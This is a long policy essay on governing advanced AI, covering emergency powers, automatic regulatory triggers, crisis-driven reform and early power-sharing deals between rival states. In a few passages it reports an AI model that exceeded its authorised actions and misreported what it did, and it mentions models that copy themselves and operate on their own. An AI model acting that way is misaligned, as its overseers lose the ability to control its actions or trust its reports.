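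A government would face less competitive pressure than Anthropic because it can bind every company in its territory. Competition would weaken its resolve mainly where foreign developers are close behind. But its officials would have the same ambiguous test results, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute them.

OpenAI's recent experience is more encouraging. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its own actions properly, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

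This shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product because of its own tests. But the decision was easier than the one Anthropic had promised to make. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI also had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Shelving one release also left the company free to continue developing others.

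The comparison with a predecessor probably helped too, because it is much easier to tell whether a model behaves worse than the last one than to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A regulator could likewise require each new model to do at least as well as the one before on certain safety tests. But a model could behave slightly better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous because it is far more capable.

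### Waiting for a crisis

If ambiguous evidence does not move governments, a disaster might. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding international rules on AI may become possible only once a crisis has made inaction too damaging. It compares the responses to three earlier crises.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments managed this because the crisis hurt all the major economies, people understood how it had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and authority to act. The Covid-19 pandemic killed more than 7 million people by the official count but led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next one. Countries argued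 over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so organisations had the option of protecting themselves, but many, including the health service, had not installed it. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the jurisdiction to take charge.

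Three cases are too few to prove a theory of crises, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that people still dispute how well the financial response worked. Their most useful finding is that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. Political attention also fades, so a government that starts drafting after the disaster may finish too late. In 2016, countries agreed fairly quickly to phase down a group of climate-warming refrigerants because American officials had drafted the amendment years before. This strongly supports preparation, including drafting treaties that nobody yet has the votes to pass.

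It gives little support for relying on a crisis as the trigger. The crisis would have to be bad enough to change minds but mild enough for society to recover, and nobody can arrange that. An AI disaster might also resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis. Investigators may struggle to establish what an AI system did, and if the harm falls mainly on one country, its rivals may see the disaster as an advantage.

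### Acting too readily

A government with new powers may also use them when it should not. Winter and Bullock describe this objection as the worry that regulators with hammers will "hallucinate nails". Career incentives make this plausible, since an office created to restrict dangerous AI looks unnecessary if it never finds any.

Winter and Bullock reply that it would be short-sighted to keep regulators weak for fear that they will regulate too much. They would rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators, and they point out that testing, reporting and hiring are not easily abused powers. They also expect a better-informed government to need less heavy-handed measures in an emergency.

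The point about information is convincing. If officials had known more about rival systems when they forced Anthropic to suspend its models in June 2026, they might have chosen a narrower response. The episode also shows that the American government already has at least one blunt power over AI developers, so keeping its testers weak would mostly mean that it uses that power with less knowledge of the systems it is restricting.

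Winter and Bullock's programme, however, is safe largely because it gives officials so little power to restrict anything, and an option requires a credible right to act. If the US Congress waits until the danger appears to grant that right, it may act too late. Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. If Congress grants the right in advance, legislators can no longer dismiss the objection about hammers by saying that officials will only be gathering information. Both choices carry risks, and a narrow power that officials can use only in defined circumstances is probably the best compromise.

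### Abuse of power

A more serious fear is that officials will use their powers to punish opponents or keep themselves in office. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) illustrates the risk. In April 2026 they wrote that the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation. The steps the government had taken or threatened included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model.

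A government might also need to take those steps within hours if a model were truly dangerous. A law cannot easily permit the emergency use while forbidding the vindictive one, because both begin with an official declaring that a company threatens national security.

If the powers created by preparation are abused, society could lose more than the money spent on preparing. Suppose a new power has a 2 per cent chance of being abused, and society would lose 200 if it were. The expected loss from abuse is then 4. For a government that acts in 70 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of benign ones, this would lower the option's value from 8.8 to 4.8, slightly less than the 5 it spends on preparation. Nobody knows the real chance of abuse, but it depends on who holds office and how well courts and legislatures can restrain them.

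Besides leaving out new emergency powers, Winter and Bullock suggest that governments use only AI systems that follow the law. Researchers would develop tests of whether a system refuses illegal orders, and legislation would bar officials from using systems that do badly.

This could be a valuable safeguard against an official who wants an AI system to spy on political opponents. It would do much less in a dispute like Anthropic's, in which people give the orders and the government says the law supports it. Declining to create new powers would not restrict existing ones either, and the government did not need any of Winter and Bullock's proposals to threaten Anthropic. A legislature that wants to keep the option but prevent its abuse should also consider narrowing existing emergency powers, for example by requiring officials to show a court their technical evidence within days.

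Their distinction between kinds of capacity is sound, though. An excellent testing office helps a government protect people but does little to help it oppress them. The ability to shut down any data centre in the country could serve either purpose.

### Democratic control

Flexible powers can also weaken democracy without anyone abusing them. An agency can update a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law, but voters can't remove its staff. If Congress lets the agency act even faster by skipping the usual public comment period, the public loses a chance to object. Winter and Bullock note that the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much rulemaking power Congress can hand to agencies, partly because of concerns like these.

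They accept that a balance is necessary, but argue that a lack of preparation is a greater threat to democracy. As an example, they cite the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the American government to ban private work on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. A government that has built up other options would be less likely to rush into something so drastic, and the public would have more time to debate the alternatives.

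This argument is a fair reply to someone who wants no preparation. It is weaker as a defence of any particular delegation, because almost any arrangement looks democratic compared with a crash programme run by the security services. It also assumes that the public learns what the government learns. Confidential reports inform officials, but voters can judge the officials' decisions only if some of the evidence is public. The reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its test results would therefore weaken democratic control even if the testing continued.

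A legislature can delegate technical questions without giving up political ones. For example, it could let an agency decide which models count as highly capable, but require a vote of elected members to keep any restriction in force beyond 60 days. The agency could then respond quickly, but would have to persuade politicians before a temporary measure became lasting policy.

### Rules that take effect automatically

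Governments could reduce hesitation and arbitrary action by deciding in advance what will trigger a response, as in the conditional rules that Winter and Bullock favour. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that come into force under defined conditions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. The powers would let officials demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions on AI systems.

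Banking already has a rule of this type. Regulators score the largest international banks on their importance to the financial system. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements, without anyone first having to accuse it of wrongdoing or win a political argument about it.

A crude automatic rule can be better than leaving the decision to a hesitant government. Suppose a rule would apply in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of benign ones. In the main example, the option would be worth 8 under this rule. It would be worth only 4 if a government used its own judgement and acted in 40 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of benign ones. But if the government acted in 70 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of benign ones, the option would be worth 8.8, slightly more than under the rule. The case for automatic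 rules therefore depends on how much a country trusts its officials to act.

Anthropic's record shows how easily a trigger can be wrong. The company originally required stricter safeguards automatically if a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024 it decided that the levels of ability it had first considered did not require those safeguards. It replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that leads to further testing and faster preparation. If the original trigger had been part of a statute, correcting it might have taken a new law.

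Anthropic could correct the mistake easily because it writes its own policy, and it published three further versions between April and May 2026. The same freedom let it drop the implied commitment to pause. A company that can change its own trigger at will can easily fix it but can also escape it, so a government should give the power to revise a trigger to people who would not suffer if it took effect. For instance, it could let an independent regulator adjust the threshold after publishing its reasons, but not a company that was about to cross it.

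Someone other than the developer also has to do the measuring, because of the incentive Williams and Freund describe. Even then, some tests will neither confirm danger nor rule it out. A rule can settle in advance what happens in such cases. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards whenever it could not be sure, which makes sense when that means better security or closer monitoring. Requiring a halt in every ambiguous case would be much more disruptive, and most of those cases might be harmless.

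The response to a trigger should depend on how reliable the trigger is. A sensitive trigger can safely lead to more testing, and a short delay to release may be tolerable on moderately strong evidence. A long halt needs very clear evidence or a deliberate decision by people who answer to voters.

Officials could also have the power to cancel an automatic restriction. Suppose the rule that applies in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of benign ones takes effect unless they stop it. If they cancel three-quarters of the false alarms and one in eight of the real ones, the rule's value rises from 8 to 10. If they give in to lobbying and cancel half of both kinds, it falls to 4. The better result would be more likely if officials had to explain publicly, for each cancellation, why they thought a dangerous-looking system was safe.

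## When uncertainty favours committing early

An automatic trigger limits a government's freedom to choose later so that the choice will be more reliable. Sometimes a government has reason to give up freedom much sooner, while it still knows very little. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house, but after the strike it is too late to make one.

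### Agreements that have to come first

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. It exempts deals that depend on shared ignorance from the common advice to put off lasting decisions until people know more. In the most important one, the United States and China agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain an unbeatable lead.

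A hypothetical example shows why two countries might both agree to share resources before they know who will control them. Countries A and B each have an even chance of gaining all 100 units, and the loser gets nothing. The value of a country's holdings is the square root of their size, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0, so the race is worth 5 to each country on average. An equal split gives each country 50 units, worth about 7.1, so both prefer it. But once A has won, sharing equally would reduce the value of A's holdings from 10 to about 7.1, and B would have nothing to offer in return.

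The next table shows how the room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict.

| Chance that A wins | Smallest sure share A would accept | Smallest sure share B would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

News can also make the odds more even, but on average waiting still reduces what is left to bargain over. If A's chance is 70 per cent and the next year's news is equally likely to move it to 50 or 90, the units left to bargain over will fall from 42 to an average of 34. Forethought proves that the same holds in its own model, whatever the starting odds.

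This reverses the lesson of the land example. Fisher's planner can't lose by learning because she can ignore what she learns, but two rivals can't both ignore news about who will win, since the one it favours will ask for more. Economists usually trace the point to a 1971 paper by Jack Hirshleifer. *Risk sharing with private and public information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) summarises this conventional view, in which better information about people's future incomes destroys their opportunities to insure one another. *The Two Faces of Information* adds that the same information helps people protect themselves, so its overall effect can be good or bad.

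Only knowledge about who will win makes a deal on sharing the gains from AI harder to reach. Evidence that AI endangers everyone could make one easier. A government can therefore wait to learn how dangerous AI is and still have reason to agree early on how to share the gains. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability also reveals how far ahead the developer is.

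### What such a deal requires

Forethought assumes that both powers would rather have a sure share than a gamble on everything, that both expect one side to dominate without a deal, and that they agree on the odds. A government that cares mainly about coming first would not meet the first condition. Agreement on the odds is also hard to expect under deep uncertainty. If A and B each think they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 56 of the 100 units, and no deal is possible.

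Enforcement is harder still, because no higher authority can make a superpower keep its word, and sanctions mean little to a country that has already won. Forethought suggests the two powers grow at the same pace, so that each can punish small breaches by the other. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. AI systems might also enforce the terms against the country that built them, but nobody will have tested such systems early in the transition. Forethought considers power-sharing deals between states or companies the most promising but least tractable kind of early deal.

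The deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold. In the example, a country that would end up with nothing after any breach should still sign if the chance of a breach is below about 29 per cent.

Countries that expect to grow stronger are harder to persuade to join a treaty. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that they give up more by joining one that is difficult to leave, so they often demand a larger share of the benefits or an easier exit. An easy exit would defeat the purpose of a power-sharing deal, because the winner would leave. A larger share is the better concession, and in Forethought's model the weaker side can offer one and still gain from the deal.

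### Locking in a mistake

The main danger is that people will bind themselves before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought recounts that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Many sellers would have refused the bargain if they had understood it, so they did not simply lose a fair bet.

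As safeguards, Forethought proposes that a deal could become void if a trusted judge later found that one side had badly misunderstood it, or that it could expire, or cover only the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) found in a random sample of international agreements that greater uncertainty makes states more likely to limit an agreement's duration. But an expiry date weakens a power-sharing deal, because each side has reason to race for a stronger position before the terms reopen.

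A limit on how much anyone can commit looks better. Suppose A and B agree only that the winner will leave the loser 10 units. The race is then worth 6.3 to each on average, so this small guarantee achieves almost two-thirds of what an equal split would. Keeping this promise lowers the winner's value only from 10 to 9.5, so the winner has less reason to break it. The guarantee also narrows the gap between winning and losing, so both countries have less reason to take risks with safety to come first.

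All of this assumes that somebody wins, because there will be nothing to divide if people lose control of AI altogether. One reader who replied to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Forethought's paper, would much prefer the two powers to agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus that they can do so safely.

### What a revocable promise is worth

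Commitment can be valuable even when there are no spoils to share. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet can see that the offer is final. If the seller doesn't know, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing, and if the seller has made a similar bet on $19,000, there is no sale.

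A government can back out of a promise to respond to an attack, just as it can back out of an ordinary offer. *Credible Commitments* explains how American troops in Europe made such a promise believable during the Cold War. A Soviet invasion would have had to kill so many of them that the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war. A government that says only that it will consider its options if it finds a rival's secret AI project may deter nobody. But evidence of a secret project will often be ambiguous, and an automatic response could start a conflict over a false alarm, so a small penalty that follows quickly and reliably is safer to promise than a drastic one.

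Governments also need people to believe that they will keep a policy in place. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government may have good reason to announce a policy and, once people have relied on it, equally good reason to drop it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) gives the example of a tax cut meant to encourage companies to invest. Once they have invested, the government can raise more revenue by withdrawing the tax cut, so companies that foresee this may not invest at all.

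Incident reporting could fail for the same reason. Officials might promise not to punish AI companies for what they disclose about near misses, but they would be tempted to prosecute when a shocking report arrived. Companies that expect this will disclose as little as they can. To get the information their other options depend on, officials may therefore have to give up the option of using the reports as evidence.

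Trade policy offers the best measurement of what an unused option can cost. From 1980 China paid the low tariffs that the United States charged most countries, but Congress could withdraw them. It voted every year in the 1990s on whether to do so, but never did. Withdrawal would have raised the average tariff in 2000 from 4 per cent to 31 per cent. Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, estimate that ending this threat when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 explains over a third of the growth in China's exports to America between 2000 and 2005. American consumers gained as much as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points, but American manufacturing sales and employment fell by at least 1 per cent, according to the American Economic Association.

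*Trade-Policy Dynamics* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of that growth to a delayed response to the original tariff cut of 1980. It still finds that the uncertainty did a lot of harm, but earlier. By 1985 trade had made about a third of its adjustment to the lower tariffs, and in the paper's model it would have made about 90 per cent if companies had been sure the cut would last.

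Uncertainty about AI rules may have similar effects. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) finds mixed evidence on whether regulation slows innovation, but more consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation does, especially for small companies. The largest AI developers do not seem much deterred. Although the rules were far from settled, corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in Whittaker's *AI and the Economy*.

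Uncertainty may do more harm to the businesses that regulation will need. Suppose training AI auditors costs a firm 10 and will earn it 16 if audits become compulsory. At even odds the firm expects to earn 8, which is less than the training costs, so it trains nobody. If legislators later decide to require audits, they will find few auditors, so waiting will have made the option to require audits less valuable. Illinois avoided this problem by setting a date for compulsory audits well in advance.

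This is a problem for Winter and Bullock, who want governments to avoid early rules while building the power to impose them. Companies can't easily tell whether such a government is holding back or about to act. Kydland and Prescott's work suggests a compromise. Rigid rules leave a government unable to respond to surprises, so many countries gave independent central banks a fixed goal of stable prices but let them set interest rates. An AI regulator could similarly have a fixed purpose but be free to change its rules through a published procedure.

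### Who will hold the option

Whether a government keeps its choices open or binds itself, the result depends on who is in power later. One argument for preventing extinction is that it lets later generations decide whether humanity should continue. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that people living in the worst futures would probably be unable or unwilling to end civilisation, even if that would be best. The philosophy thesis written in reply to Bostrom makes much the same objection.

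The post quotes several writers who had made similar points. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious rulers, possibly including AI systems, who would make worse decisions than people today. Lukas Gloor thinks people often overrate the argument from option value, but he still gives it some weight, partly because later discoveries could change which risks seem worst.

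Although the post is about preventing extinction and not about keeping options open in general, its reasoning applies to AI policy when bad government and danger tend to occur together. Suppose the next government is equally likely to be careful or reckless. Under the careful one, AI has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the government always intervenes if it is. Under the reckless one, the chance is 35 per cent, and the government never intervenes. With the losses from the main example, an analyst who used only the averages (a 20 per cent chance of danger and a government that intervenes half the time) would value the option at 8. It is worth only 2, because only the careful government uses it, and AI is seldom dangerous under that government.

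The objection is weaker for policy than for extinction in two other ways. Officials only have to restrain a company or a product, often one that threatens them too, rather than make an extraordinary moral choice on behalf of humanity. The decisions are also years away rather than centuries, so people alive now can influence who makes them.

Some kinds of preparation also depend less on who is in office. Journalists, courts, opposition parties and other countries can act on published test results even if ministers ignore them. Anyone who doubts that future leaders will be wise should therefore favour public information and divided powers.

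Winter and Bullock say that their strategy is about preserving "democratic governments' ability to make good decisions" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 456*). If a government stops being democratic, its expert staff and legal powers will serve whoever has taken over. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, mention the fear that AI surveillance could help a dictator stay in power for a very long time. A country that wants to keep its options open therefore has to rule out letting a single person or group decide everything.

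### Telling protection from foreclosure

Constitutional limits resemble the deal between A and B. A party has reason to accept limits on the winner of the next election only if it might lose. Such limits are therefore easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will control the most powerful AI.

A commitment that restrains one party protects later choice if other people have more options than they would without it and can revise it through a procedure that the restrained party does not control. The next table applies this test.

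| Commitment | What it prevents | What it keeps open | Who can undo it | Protects later choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term limits for a president | An incumbent staying on | A change of leader and policy | A broad majority, by constitutional amendment | Yes |
| A guaranteed minimum share for the loser of an AI race | The winner taking everything | More than one centre of power | Both sides together | Yes, if it holds |
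| A long ban on state AI laws with no federal replacement | Any state regulating AI | Very little, though companies gain certainty | Congress | Mostly no |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | Any later recall | Wider use and study of the model | Nobody | No |

The difficulty of revising a commitment should depend on its purpose. A term limit protects nobody if the president can lift it alone, but a constitution that no majority could ever change would let one generation bind all later ones. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* finds that trade agreements last longer and are easier to reach when countries can temporarily suspend their obligations by accepting a penalty fixed in advance. A moderate penalty of this kind makes sense for technical AI rules, but it would be dangerous for limits on power, because the people most eager to escape those limits may be able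 to bear almost any penalty.

Schmidt and Barrett suggest that, since people can't foresee much, reformers should aim for institutions that are "better at getting better", for instance by making it easier to experiment and learn. By that standard, a treaty against building superintelligence would be much easier to defend if it specified what evidence would end the ban and who would judge that evidence. A permanent ban would still apply even if people learned how to build superintelligence safely. The judges could not be the companies waiting to build it, or a government that expected to control the result.
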